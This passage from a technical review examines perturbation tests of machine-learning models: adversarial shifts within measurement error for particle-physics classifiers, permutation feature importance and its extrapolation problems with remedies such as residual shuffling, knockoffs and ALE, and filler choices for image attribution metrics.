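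One of the seven candidates flipped at s = 1. The other six flipped only at about s = 10, where the assumed errors are as large as the readings. The experiment rules out errors that large. In simulations, electron neutrinos that the network had misclassified as tau neutrinos usually flipped at s of about 1 or less, while correctly identified tau neutrinos flipped only at much larger values. The candidate that flipped at s = 1 may therefore be background. One background event among the seven is consistent with the expected 0.5, but one event is too few to test that estimate.

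To check whether fragile decisions were simply those made with low confidence, the researchers used data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, where networks classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by quarks and gluons. They chose 200 jets that the network had classified with at least 87% confidence, half of them wrongly. The wrong classifications still flipped more easily, so the search provided information that the network's confidence did not.

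For the jets, however, the researchers had no realistic error model because the network has more than 600 inputs with errors that are hard to quantify. They varied one overall scale instead. This lets them compare jets with each other, but it doesn't show whether a real measurement error could change any jet's classification.

### Shifts that pass the usual checks

MiniFool alters each event separately, so it can move the same feature in the same direction in most events. Physicists would notice the resulting change in the feature's distribution. An earlier method by many of the same researchers, described in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), replaces features with values drawn at random from their own distributions, up to 100 times per event, until the network's prediction changes. This nearly preserves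 each feature's distribution but breaks the correlations between features.

To avoid both problems, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, set four requirements for a plausible perturbation:

1. Every shift stays within the feature's measurement uncertainty.
2. The distribution of each feature shows no visible change.
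3. The shifts have no preferred direction and look like normal errors centred on zero.
4. Correlations between features survive, to as high an order as anyone can practically check.

They made each feature's error proportional to its value, σᵢ = fᵢ|xᵢ|, with fᵢ at 2% for momentum and 0.1% for angles in the first two of their three tasks. No feature could move by more than 3σᵢ. Within these limits, they searched for the shifts that maximise

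loss − 0.5 × (distortion of the feature distributions) − 0.5 × (average squared shift)

The distortion term compares histograms of each feature before and after the change, and the last term measures shifts in units of σᵢ. The search starts from the original events and repeats three steps up to 20 times:

1. Calculate how this total changes with each input.
2. Move each input a little in the direction that raises the total, taking smaller steps for inputs that have already moved far.
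3. Pull back any input that has moved more than 3σᵢ.

They tried this on three tasks with simulated proton collisions. A small network with 12 inputs distinguished collisions that produce pairs of top quarks from those that produce pairs of W bosons. A graph network, which links neighbouring particle tracks, classified jets as coming from a quark or a gluon. A transformer classified events by whether their missing transverse energy, a sideways imbalance that can indicate an invisible particle, was above 60 GeV. They compared each network with a simple rule that applies fixed thresholds to a few quantities.

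The table gives two measures of performance. Signal efficiency is the share of wanted events that a classifier accepts while rejecting a fixed share of the background. AUC is the probability that a random wanted event scores higher than a random background event. It is the area under the curve that plots signal efficiency against the share of background wrongly accepted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

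| Task | Network's efficiency, original → perturbed | Network's AUC, original → perturbed | Simple rule's efficiency, original → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks (small network) | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.394 → 0.394 |
| Quark or gluon (graph network) | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.571 → 0.563 |
| Missing energy (transformer) | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.405 → 0.401 |

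Most of the events that changed class had scores close to the cutoff. The researchers trained a second classifier to tell original top-quark events from perturbed ones, and it did no better than guessing (AUC 0.495). The distributions of single features and the correlations between pairs of features hardly changed.

The small network lost the most, which Flek and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a few important inputs. But the three tests used different data, inputs and error sizes, so they can't show which type of network is most robust.

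### What the losses mean

The fourth requirement is the hardest to reconcile with the results. The search formula doesn't directly preserve correlations. Flek and colleagues rely on the shifts being small, but they later say that the procedure changes higher-order and nonlinear correlations, meaning relationships that involve several features at once or don't follow a straight line.

AUC depends only on the joint distribution of the features within each class, so it cannot change unless at least one of those distributions does. Its fall from 0.842 to 0.815 therefore proves that the perturbation changed at least one of them, even though the usual checks did not detect the change. The perturbed events are hard to detect, which is a weaker property than being on-distribution.

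The third requirement may exclude errors that do occur, such as the bias of a miscalibrated instrument. The penalty meant to enforce it is also an odd choice, because it averages the squared shifts and so is just as large when every event moves up by one σ as when half move up and half move down by the same amount. This penalty discourages large shifts, but preventing one-sided shifts is left to the histogram penalty.

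Making errors proportional to the readings is also a problem when an input's zero point is arbitrary. The top-quark network receives angles around the beam, measured from a direction chosen by convention. A particle at 3 radians gets ten times the error of one at 0.3 radians, although the detector may measure both equally well.

In the missing-energy task, one sideways component of a track's momentum has an error of 4% and the other only 0.1%. A real error in the size of the momentum would change both by the same percentage. Changing only one component by 4% turns a track at 45 degrees by about one degree. The other two tasks allow an error of only 0.1% in angles.

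Even with a perfect error model, the search wouldn't show how much real errors usually reduce performance. It chooses each shift using the network's slopes and the correct answer, neither of which is available to a detector. Flek and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an "envelope" for possible effects, not a bias that must exist in nature.

The effect found by a search isn't a guaranteed upper limit either, because the search may have missed a worse shift. Nachman and Shimmin call the effect of any particular attack a "lower bound for the upper bound", meaning that the true worst case is at least this bad and may be worse. When Flek and colleagues tried a second search method on the top-quark network, efficiency fell further, to 0.572, but AUC fell less, to 0.822. A search that finds no harmful shift doesn't prove that a network is safe, because it may have missed one.

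Flek and colleagues report no comparison with random shifts of the same size, so the table doesn't show how much of each loss comes from choosing the shifts deliberately. Random errors push some events over the cutoff and others back, so they may reduce overall efficiency very little. If so, nearly all of the 0.020 loss comes from the deliberate choice, and it matters only if some real effect follows a similar pattern. If random errors reduce efficiency nearly as much as the chosen shifts do, the network is sensitive to ordinary noise.

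Nachman and Shimmin plotted the effect of random shifts beside that of chosen ones, which had reduced the expected statistical significance of a discovery by about 30%. To make random shifts that closely match the chosen ones, a tester can take the shifts that the search found, in units of σ, and reassign them to other events at random. This keeps their sizes but removes their link to the network's slopes.

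The comparison with simple rules also favours the rules, because the search chose its shifts to change the networks' outputs. The top-quark rule requires, among other things, that the jet with the most momentum has more than 60 GeV. A search aimed at this rule could make an event fail by lowering that jet from 61 GeV by 2%, a shift of one σ. The rule's unchanged efficiency shows that it depends on different features of the events than the networks do, not that it resists every small error. Even after the attack, the network accepted 58.0% of top-quark events, against the rule's 39.4%.

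### Training on perturbed inputs

If a search finds a weakness, developers can add the perturbed inputs to the training data, which works better than adding random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the digits they had altered with the single-step method. Training on both normal and altered digits reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left that error rate at 86% to 90%, because most random noise barely affects the output and so gives the network little to learn from.

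*Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a network that identifies the type of quark behind a jet. When each of the network's 184 inputs moved by up to 0.05 standard deviations, the AUC for separating bottom-quark jets from light ones fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At a cutoff that lets through 1% of light jets, the network would find 60% of the bottom-quark jets instead of 73%.

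Stein and colleagues then trained a second network on perturbed jets only. It did almost as well as the first on normal jets, and its performance dropped less under attack. For separating charm-quark jets from light ones, performance fell by 8.2%, compared with 21% for the first network. They ran a new search against each network, which matters because shifts that harm one may not harm another.

They also tested both networks with shifts chosen without using the network's slopes, since real faults in a simulation aren't chosen to harm the network. The second network lost about half as much AUC as the first under random noise, and did better when all the features moved up or down together. Training on shifts chosen using the slopes therefore gave some protection against ordinary errors, although less than against the attack itself.

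Flek and colleagues retrained their three networks on original and perturbed events together:

| Task | Efficiency on original events before retraining | On original events after | On perturbed events after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.614 |
| Quark or gluon | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| Missing energy | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.488 |

The losses under perturbation largely disappeared, but the transformer's efficiency on original events fell by 0.010, about as much as the attack had lowered it. The graph network improved on original events, possibly because it had twice as many training examples. Training a network on original events plus randomly perturbed copies would have tested that explanation.

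The retrained networks may also be less robust than they appear. Flek and colleagues describe using the original network to make one set of perturbed events, then splitting that set into training and test sets. A new search against a retrained network might find new weaknesses. The search also uses the correct answer to choose each shift, so the shifts can contain clues to that answer, which a network trained on them may learn to use. Two of the three retrained networks did slightly better on perturbed events than on original ones, as we would expect if they had learned to use such clues, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

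Physicists mainly want a network that works as well on real collisions as on simulated ones, and resistance to chosen shifts doesn't guarantee that. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Stein and colleagues, makes this distinction and notes that the attacks depend on the properties of the network. The best evidence therefore comes from real data. *A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023) compared the two kinds of training on collisions that CMS recorded in 2017. Training on perturbed inputs made the network's results on real and simulated jets much more similar, though the test covered only a limited selection of collisions.

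CMS has since adopted the method. Sarkar (2026), in *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, reports that the experiment's best network for identifying heavy quarks in jets is trained on distorted inputs to make it less sensitive to errors in the simulation. That network also differs from earlier ones in its design and tasks, so its better performance can't be attributed to the training method alone.

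## Replacing a column without creating impossible records

A measurement error changes a reading slightly, but a removal test discards the reading altogether. For tables of data, the best-known removal test is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The tester shuffles one column among the records, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered table and measures how much worse its predictions become:

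importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error on the original table

The error is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. Because the shuffle is random, testers repeat it several times and average the results. The method works with any model and needs no retraining.

Shuffling is a form of marginal draw, so every value is real but the new combinations may be impossible. If a tester shuffles the number of pregnancies in a hospital table that covers both sexes, the new table will list pregnancies for some men. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives other examples, such as people who finished high school before they were born, or patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average.

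Mase and colleagues therefore call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a column hardly affects accuracy, the model probably makes little use of it. But a sharp drop in accuracy may mean either that the model relies on the column or that it extrapolates badly on impossible records.

### Why correlated columns get inflated scores

The statistician Giles Hooker and colleagues designed a simulation to demonstrate the problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, later reran it. The target depends on ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

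y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The first two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the others are independent. Borgonovo's team trained three models on 2,000 records: a linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value x with an unrelated value x′ changes the prediction by β(x′ − x), where β is the feature's weight. The expected score is the average square of this change, which equals 2β² times the feature's variance. The variance here is 1/12, so a weight of 1 gives a score of 0.167 and a weight of 1.5 gives 0.375. The score doesn't depend on correlation between features, so the linear regression gives x₁ and x₂ about the same scores as x₃, x₄ and x₅. The regression still has to extrapolate, but it does so correctly because the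 true relationship is also linear.

In the original experiment, the flexible models ranked x₁ and x₂ higher when the two were strongly correlated. One reason is that when two features are nearly equal in every record, a network can learn their combined effect from the data but not how to divide it between them. A network that computes x₁ + x₂ and one that computes 1.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ make almost the same predictions on real records. Permutation scores depend on the squares of the weights, which add up to 2 for the first network and 3.28 for the second. Any uneven division raises the total. The network's output may also bend up or down where there are no data, and because of the squaring, both kinds of error increase the measured importance.

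Random forests have a different problem. Each tree divides the records into groups by splitting on one feature at a time, then predicts the average of each group. Because x₁ and x₂ rise together, a tree that splits on x₁ also picks up most of the effect of x₂. On its own, x₁ appears to have a weight of about 1.9, more than the 1.5 of x₁₀, so the trees often split on x₁ and x₂. When shuffling produces a high x₁ with a low x₂, a tree may place the record in a group where both were high and predict a value that is far too high.

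When Borgonovo and colleagues reran the test, only the random forest gave the pair too much importance. The neural network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forest, and had probably learned something close to the true formula.

Neural networks extrapolate worse with less data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained 100 networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 records with two nearly equal features and the true formula x₁ + x₂². The square roots of the permutation scores averaged 0.47 and 0.51, but would have been about 0.41 and 0.43 if the networks had extrapolated correctly. In the most extreme case they were 0.20 and 0.93. Yet the networks predicted ordinary records about as well as the noise allowed.

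In another of their experiments, with 10,000 records, a neural network ranked the features correctly. A random forest that was equally accurate on ordinary records ranked one feature above a more important one, where the two had a correlation of 0.9. A model's accuracy on ordinary records therefore doesn't show whether its permutation scores are reliable.

### Shuffling only what the other columns cannot predict

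The simplest remedy is to shuffle a column only among similar records, such as shuffling the number of pregnancies among women of about the same age. This works well when only one or two other columns matter. With many correlated columns, few records are similar on all of them, so the groups have to include less similar records, and shuffling again creates unrealistic combinations.

Another approach is to predict the column from all the others and shuffle only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. If someone weighs 76 kilograms and their other features predict 70, the residual is +6. If the shuffle gives this residual to someone with a predicted weight of 90, their new weight is 96. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that this method requires the residuals to be independent of the other features, which is a restrictive assumption but holds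 for jointly normal data.

Borgonovo and colleagues therefore make each column normal before they shuffle the residuals:

1. Convert every column to normal scores by replacing each value with the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and a value higher than 90% of the column becomes 1.28.
2. Predict the chosen column's scores from the other columns' scores, using a regression that can follow curves.
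3. Subtract the predictions from the actual scores and shuffle the resulting residuals among the records.
4. Add each record's new residual to its prediction.
5. Convert the new scores back to the original units by reversing step 1.

Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their normal scores have a correlation of 0.95. One record has x₁ = 0.90 and x₂ = 0.85, which convert to scores of 1.28 and 1.04. The predicted score for x₁ is 0.95 × 1.04, or about 0.98, so the residual is 0.30. Replacing that residual with −0.40 from another record gives a new score of 0.58, which converts back to x₁ = 0.72, whereas an ordinary shuffle could have given x₁ = 0.05.

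The conversion also keeps values in range. Without it, a record with a predicted value of 0.95 could receive a residual of 0.12 and end up at 1.07, which is higher than any real value.

The method reproduces the data distribution if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that the columns have a joint normal distribution once each has been converted to normal scores. Each original column can have a distribution of any shape, but linear correlations between the scores must describe all the dependence between the columns.

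The new value of a feature is independent of the old one only once the other features are known, so Borgonovo and colleagues overstate the result when they call the altered table an independent copy of the original. The tester should replace one column at a time. In the example above, replacing both columns, each using the other's original values, would lower the correlation between their scores from 0.95 to 0.95³, or about 0.86.

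A Gaussian copula can make a combination rare, but it can't guarantee that the combination never occurs. The regression can also produce impossible records. It might correctly predict no pregnancies for a man, but shuffling could then give him a positive residual from a woman who had more pregnancies than predicted. Shuffling men's and women's residuals separately prevents this. The copula also works poorly for columns with only a few distinct values, because many records share the same rank. According to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, samplers that assume normal data are fast but accept only numbers. A sampler based on adversarial random forests, which learn to tell real records from synthetic ones, is slower but also handles categories.

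The regression in step 2 can also overfit. Its residuals will then be too small, so the shuffled values will hardly differ from the originals and every feature will look unimportant. Fitting the regression on some records and taking the residuals from others avoids this.

A knockoff is an artificial column that has the same relationships with the other columns as the original. Swapping the two leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The knockoff is made without using the target, so it contains no extra information about the right answer. Statisticians developed knockoffs to limit false discoveries when choosing features, but a tester can also replace the original column with one and measure how much the error rises. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs from normal scores and convert them back, which gives a similar guarantee under a Gaussian copula.

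### House prices in Boston

Borgonovo and colleagues tried both methods on a dataset of Boston-area house values with 506 records and 13 features. They first fitted a linear regression that included the product of every pair of features. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data.

Ordinary shuffling made the share of land zoned for large lots the most important feature, with a score of about 220. House values, measured in thousands of dollars, have a variance of only 84, so shuffling this one column made the regression much less accurate than predicting the average value every time. Shuffling residuals instead reduced the score to 0.72 and the score for crime from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways became the most important features.

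A regression can extrapolate so badly because of its product terms. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in the data and the formula includes 100x₁x₃ − 100x₂x₃. These two terms almost cancel for every real record. But if shuffling creates a record with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 2, the two terms together add 400 to the prediction.

SHAP had the same problem because it also combines values from different records. One record had a house value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but SHAP gave property tax a contribution of +448. Since the contributions must add up to the prediction minus the average, the other features contributed about −465 in total. The calculation used many implausible predictions, including one near −1000, which would mean a house worth minus one million dollars.

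Knockoffs reduced the score for large lots only to 54. According to the paper's theory, both methods should give the same score if the features follow a Gaussian copula. The gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that the assumption fails here or that at least one of the estimates is poor. Mase and colleagues plot two of these features and find that areas have either a lot of crime or many large lots, but never both. This pattern is hard to reproduce exactly with any method based on correlations.

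For a neural network with two layers of seven units, the ranking stayed mostly the same. Property tax and highway access came first with or without restrictions, followed by the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. But the ordinary score for highway access was about 300% higher than the score from shuffled residuals and about 200% higher than the one from knockoffs.

Extrapolation need not be the cause of this difference, which Borgonovo and colleagues describe as inflation. In a linear model, if the other columns predict 75% of a feature's variance, shuffling the residuals gives only a quarter of the ordinary score, even when the model extrapolates perfectly. The fourfold difference for highway access could therefore come entirely from its correlation with property tax and other features. For large lots, the same explanation would require the other columns to predict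 99.7% of the variance, and the absurd predictions are direct evidence of extrapolation.

*TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for inflated scores, also treats a large gap between ordinary and restricted scores as a sign of extrapolation. In its simulations, the gap appeared for correlated features but not for independent ones. Correlation alone would produce that pattern, so testers should also look at the predictions. Plotting them before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo's team did, quickly reveals impossible values.

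### What a restricted score leaves out

A restricted score measures only what the other features don't supply, which is why conditional draws made the first boiler sensor look less important than it was. For a linear model with two standardised features, Zhu and Apley show that the score equals

2β²(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them.

In Hooker's simulation, the correct restricted score is about 0.03 for x₁ and x₂ and about 0.04 for x₇, even though x₁ and x₂ each have twice the weight of x₇. Borgonovo and colleagues treat this lower score for x₁ and x₂ as their true importance. Zhu and Apley consider it misleading and think that underrating an important feature is as serious a problem as extrapolating. As with conditional draws in general, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds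 of score when features are strongly correlated.

A common mistake is to drop every feature with a low restricted score. Dropping either x₁ or x₂ alone would lose little, but dropping both would remove a large part of the signal. The tester can check for this by shuffling the two columns together, keeping each pair of values intact. The expected score for the pair is about 0.63, well above the 0.375 for x₁₀. This shuffle creates no unrealistic combinations because the pair is independent of the other eight features.

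### Retraining without the feature

The tester can also delete the column, train a new model and measure how much the error rises. This avoids impossible records, and the tester doesn't have to estimate how the features depend on one another. But the test needs at least one training run per feature, and several if the accuracy varies between runs. The results also describe the new models, not the original.

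Like restricted shuffling, retraining without the column lets correlated features make up for the missing one. In a linear model, the expected score from retraining is exactly half the score from restricted shuffling. The retrained model can still use the best estimate of the missing feature from the other columns, so the added error comes from the feature's deviation from that estimate. Restricted shuffling replaces this deviation with an unrelated one of the same typical size, which doubles the added squared error.

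*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) warns that standard t-tests of whether such scores differ from zero are invalid for both restricted shuffling and retraining, because the variance they rely on can vanish. Restricted shuffling does have the advantage that it can detect features that add nothing if either the model or the method of sampling the replacements is good.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid large changes by moving each record only a short distance. To measure the effect of age, the tester would:

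1. Divide the records into age intervals with about the same number of people in each.
2. Run the model twice for each person, with their age set to the lower and then the upper end of their interval, and record the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest to obtain a curve.

A 52-year-old might be tested at 50 and 55, but never at 21. The feature's importance is the variance of the curve over all the records. Zhu and Apley developed this score and extended it to cover interactions by linking individual differences across intervals, which produces many curves instead of one.

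If a model matches the true formula in Hooker's simulation, the expected scores are:

| Method | x₁ (weight 1, correlated) | x₇ (weight 0.5) | x₁₀ (weight 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
| Shuffling residuals | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| ALE | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.188 |

ALE ranks the features in the same order as permutation importance but extrapolates much less. For the 100 networks trained on 200 records, ALE scores varied far less between networks than permutation scores. ALE is also fast, because it needs only two model runs per record for each feature. In Zhu and Apley's laptop tests, with 10,000 to 17,333 records, ALE took at most about three seconds per feature, permutation importance with 50 shuffles took between ten seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

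However, the score depends on how differences are linked across intervals. One of Zhu and Apley's versions links the smallest differences in each interval with one another, then the next smallest, and so on. With a jagged model such as a random forest, this counts noise as interactions. It gave a score of 0.213 to a feature that had no effect in the true formula, while a version that links similar records gave 0.041. Zhu and Apley did not see inflated scores in neural networks, whose outputs are usually smoother.

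Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two ALE-based scores, and both performed poorly. One squares the difference for each interval without first adding the differences up, so the score shrinks as the intervals get narrower. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. Borgonovo and colleagues count the equal scores as an error because they ignore the correlation, but by Zhu and Apley's standard they are correct.

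Even a short step can create an impossible record, for example by changing a man's number of pregnancies from zero to one. ALE also requires ordered values, so the tester has to invent an order for a feature such as blood type.

### Using only observed records

Cohort Shapley, a method from Mase and colleagues, avoids impossible records by comparing groups of real people instead of altering anyone's record. The tester decides what counts as similar for each feature, such as an age within five years. To explain one patient's prediction, the tester starts with the average prediction for everyone in the table, then narrows the group to people whose age is similar to the patient's, then to those who also have similar blood pressure, and so on. A feature's contribution is the change in the average prediction when the tester narrows the group by that feature, averaged over all possible orders of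 the features.

In one of their examples, three features can each be 0 or 1, and the model returns x₁ − 2x₂. The combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible, and the other seven are equally common. The average prediction is −3/7 and the prediction for (0, 0, 0) is 0, so the three features' contributions must add up to 3/7. They are about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. Like the unused boiler sensor, the third feature has a small contribution because it carries information about the other two. If all eight combinations were equally common, the contributions would be −0.5, 1 and 0.

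The method needs only a table of predictions, so testers can use it on a model they can't run. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 5,278 people. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input. They found that race contributed an average of −3.6 percentage points to the difference between actual and predicted reoffending for Black defendants, and +5.4 for white defendants. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted. They caution that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

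A method that never runs the model on new inputs can't show what the model would do if one input changed. It also splits credit among correlated features, as conditional draws do, so if an auditor includes both race and a close substitute for it, race may seem to matter less than it does.

The exact calculation needs an average for every subset of features, which means 256 averages for the diabetes network's eight inputs and more than a billion for 30 inputs. Sampling some of the possible feature orders reduces the work, but it doesn't solve the shortage of similar records. If a third of 1,000 people are similar to the patient on each feature, and the features are independent, about 37 people will be similar on three given features and only one or two on six.

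The result also depends on how the tester defines similarity. If the definition is too broad, the final group contains people with quite different predictions, and the contributions explain the group's average instead of the patient's own prediction. If it is so narrow that nobody else matches the patient on even one feature, the first feature in each order gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share regardless of the model.

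## Replacing regions of images

A tester can replace a value in a table with one from another record because a column means the same thing in every row. In photographs, however, the same position may show sky in one image and a cat's ear in the next, so copying a region from another photograph usually produces an image whose parts don't match. Testers therefore fill the region with something artificial or use a generative model to create new content for it.

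### What each filler removes and adds

| Filler | What it removes | What may remain | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for every image (black, grey, the dataset's average) | Colour and texture | The region's outline | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| The region's own average colour | Texture | Colour and outline | A flat patch, often less conspicuous |
| Blur | Fine detail | Large shapes and colours | An out-of-focus area |
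| Random noise in place of the pixels | Colour, texture and shapes inside the region | The region's outline | A strong, fine-grained texture |
| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Shapes inside the region | The exact mix of colours | A texture like noise |
| Content from a generative model | Whatever the generator doesn't recreate | Anything it can infer from the surroundings | New objects or background |

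Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple fillers on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black and the average colour of the region, of the neighbouring regions and of the whole image. The attribution method LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them. A patch in the plaster's average colour still looks much like a plaster, and a patch in another colour still has the plaster's shape.

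A filler that looks empty to a person can also influence a network's prediction. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave images made entirely of filler to a version of ResNet-50, which confidently predicted some class for most of the fillers. This check takes only a few seconds. A confident prediction shows that the filler adds evidence, but an unconfident one doesn't show that the filler will be harmless when it replaces only part of a photograph.

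### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers also use fillers to judge attribution methods. Different methods often highlight different parts of the same photograph, and nobody knows the correct answer for a real network. *RISE* (2018) introduced two scores that test a ranking of the pixels by running the network:

- **Deletion:** Replace the pixels with filler, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the predicted class's probability after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small.
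- **Insertion:** Start with an image made only of filler and restore the original pixels, again starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking makes the probability rise quickly, so the area is large.

These scores are themselves perturbation tests, so they have the same weakness as the methods they evaluate. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows photographs with randomly chosen pixels deleted, blurred or averaged. The objects were still easy to see, but the networks' predictions changed. A pixel ranking can therefore get a good deletion score because the filler is scattered across the image in a way that disrupts the network. For several networks, deletion scores computed with the usual fillers hardly differed between real attribution methods and random rankings.

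To measure how much the choice of filler matters, Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and calculated deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs. Their 11 fillers included single colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one filler to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing the right filler. The team found the same problem with a vision transformer.

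Insertion rankings were more stable for ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The 80% figure depends on the distance chosen as the cutoff, but the result suggests that methods score well on insertion mainly by quickly making a very strange image look normal again, whichever filler is used.

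*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion because it starts from the real image. It adds that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out a few decisive spots, while insertion gives better scores to maps that spread importance more widely, because the restored pixels then include useful secondary details. A method can therefore do well on one score and badly on the other without being a better or worse description of the network.

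Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get one steadier number. Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 fillers and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the filler. Researchers still use the difference. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, calculates it on 1,000 images with two kinds of perturbation because the result can depend on that choice. A sensible minimum is to report scores for several fillers, along with the score of a random ranking.

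### Why even a linear model has no single best ranking

Deep networks respond to fillers in complicated ways, but Picard and colleagues show that the disagreement doesn't require a complicated network. Suppose a linear model uses three pixels:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

The pixels x₁, x₂ and x₃ have values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and contribute 0.6, 1.6 and 0.4 to the output, which is 2.6. For simplicity, the deletion score here is the sum of the outputs after each of the three replacements. Replacing x₂, x₁ and x₃ with zero, in that order, gives outputs of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, so the score is 1.4.

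The next table compares this with other orders and with random noise added to the pixels. The scores for noise are averages over many draws:

| Order of replacement | Zero | Noise that raises each pixel by 0.5 on average | Noise that lowers each pixel by 0.5 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first (x₂, x₁, x₃) | **1.4** | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Largest weight first (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2.4 | 14.8 | **0.8** |
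| Smallest weight first (x₃, x₂, x₁) | 2.8 | **12.8** | 2.8 |

Setting a pixel to zero removes its contribution from every later step, so the pixels with the largest contributions should be replaced first. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order for a linear model. RISE scores each pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. In a linear model, this score is half the pixel's contribution plus a constant, so the order is the same.

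Adding noise to a pixel changes the output by the pixel's weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's original value, so the best ranking of pixels depends only on their weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels from the largest weight to the smallest, are best in this case.

Their proof seems to contain a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each pixel by 0.5 on average. This increases the output when the weight is positive, so perturbing the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The gradient's order is best if the noise lowers the pixels instead. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score. Their broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best ranking of the same pixels in the same model still depends on whether they are replaced with zeros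 or perturbed with noise.

### Removing information while staying realistic

Picard and colleagues want a filler to remove as much information as possible without making the image unusual. They measured removal by how far the network's output scores shrank as filler replaced the image, and unusualness by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the ordinary fillers, those that removed more information also made the images more unusual.

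They then designed a filler for each network. A typical image classifier turns a photograph into a list of activations, and its last layer multiplies these by weights and adds a constant for each class. They searched for an image that sets all the activations entering the last layer to zero, leaving only the constants. To keep the image from looking like pure noise, they described it as a sum of waves, fixed the strength of each wave at its average across the dataset, and adjusted only the waves' positions. The images differed greatly between networks because each had learned to respond to different patterns.

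This filler gave a better balance between the two measures than the ordinary fillers did. But the comparison favours it, because Picard and colleagues measured removal by how much the output scores shrank, and they had optimised the filler to do almost exactly that. They also optimised it as a whole image. When a tester pastes a piece of that image into a photograph, the piece has edges and the network combines it with the remaining pixels, so the activations may not behave as intended. The filler is a reasonable choice for comparing attribution methods on one network, but it doesn't produce images that the network would receive in normal use.

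### Filling regions with a generative model

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a region with content that fits its surroundings. The new pixels are a draw conditional on the rest of the image.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for explaining classifiers of ordinary photographs. The method searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's prediction when a generator fills in everything else. It gives every pixel a probability of being kept, samples masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels and adjusts the probabilities to improve the result. This took about a minute per photograph.

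They also considered searching for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. That search picked out more irrelevant spots, probably because one class's score is easy to lower when the network has 999 others to choose from. It may switch to any of them for a trivial reason, as it does with adversarial examples.

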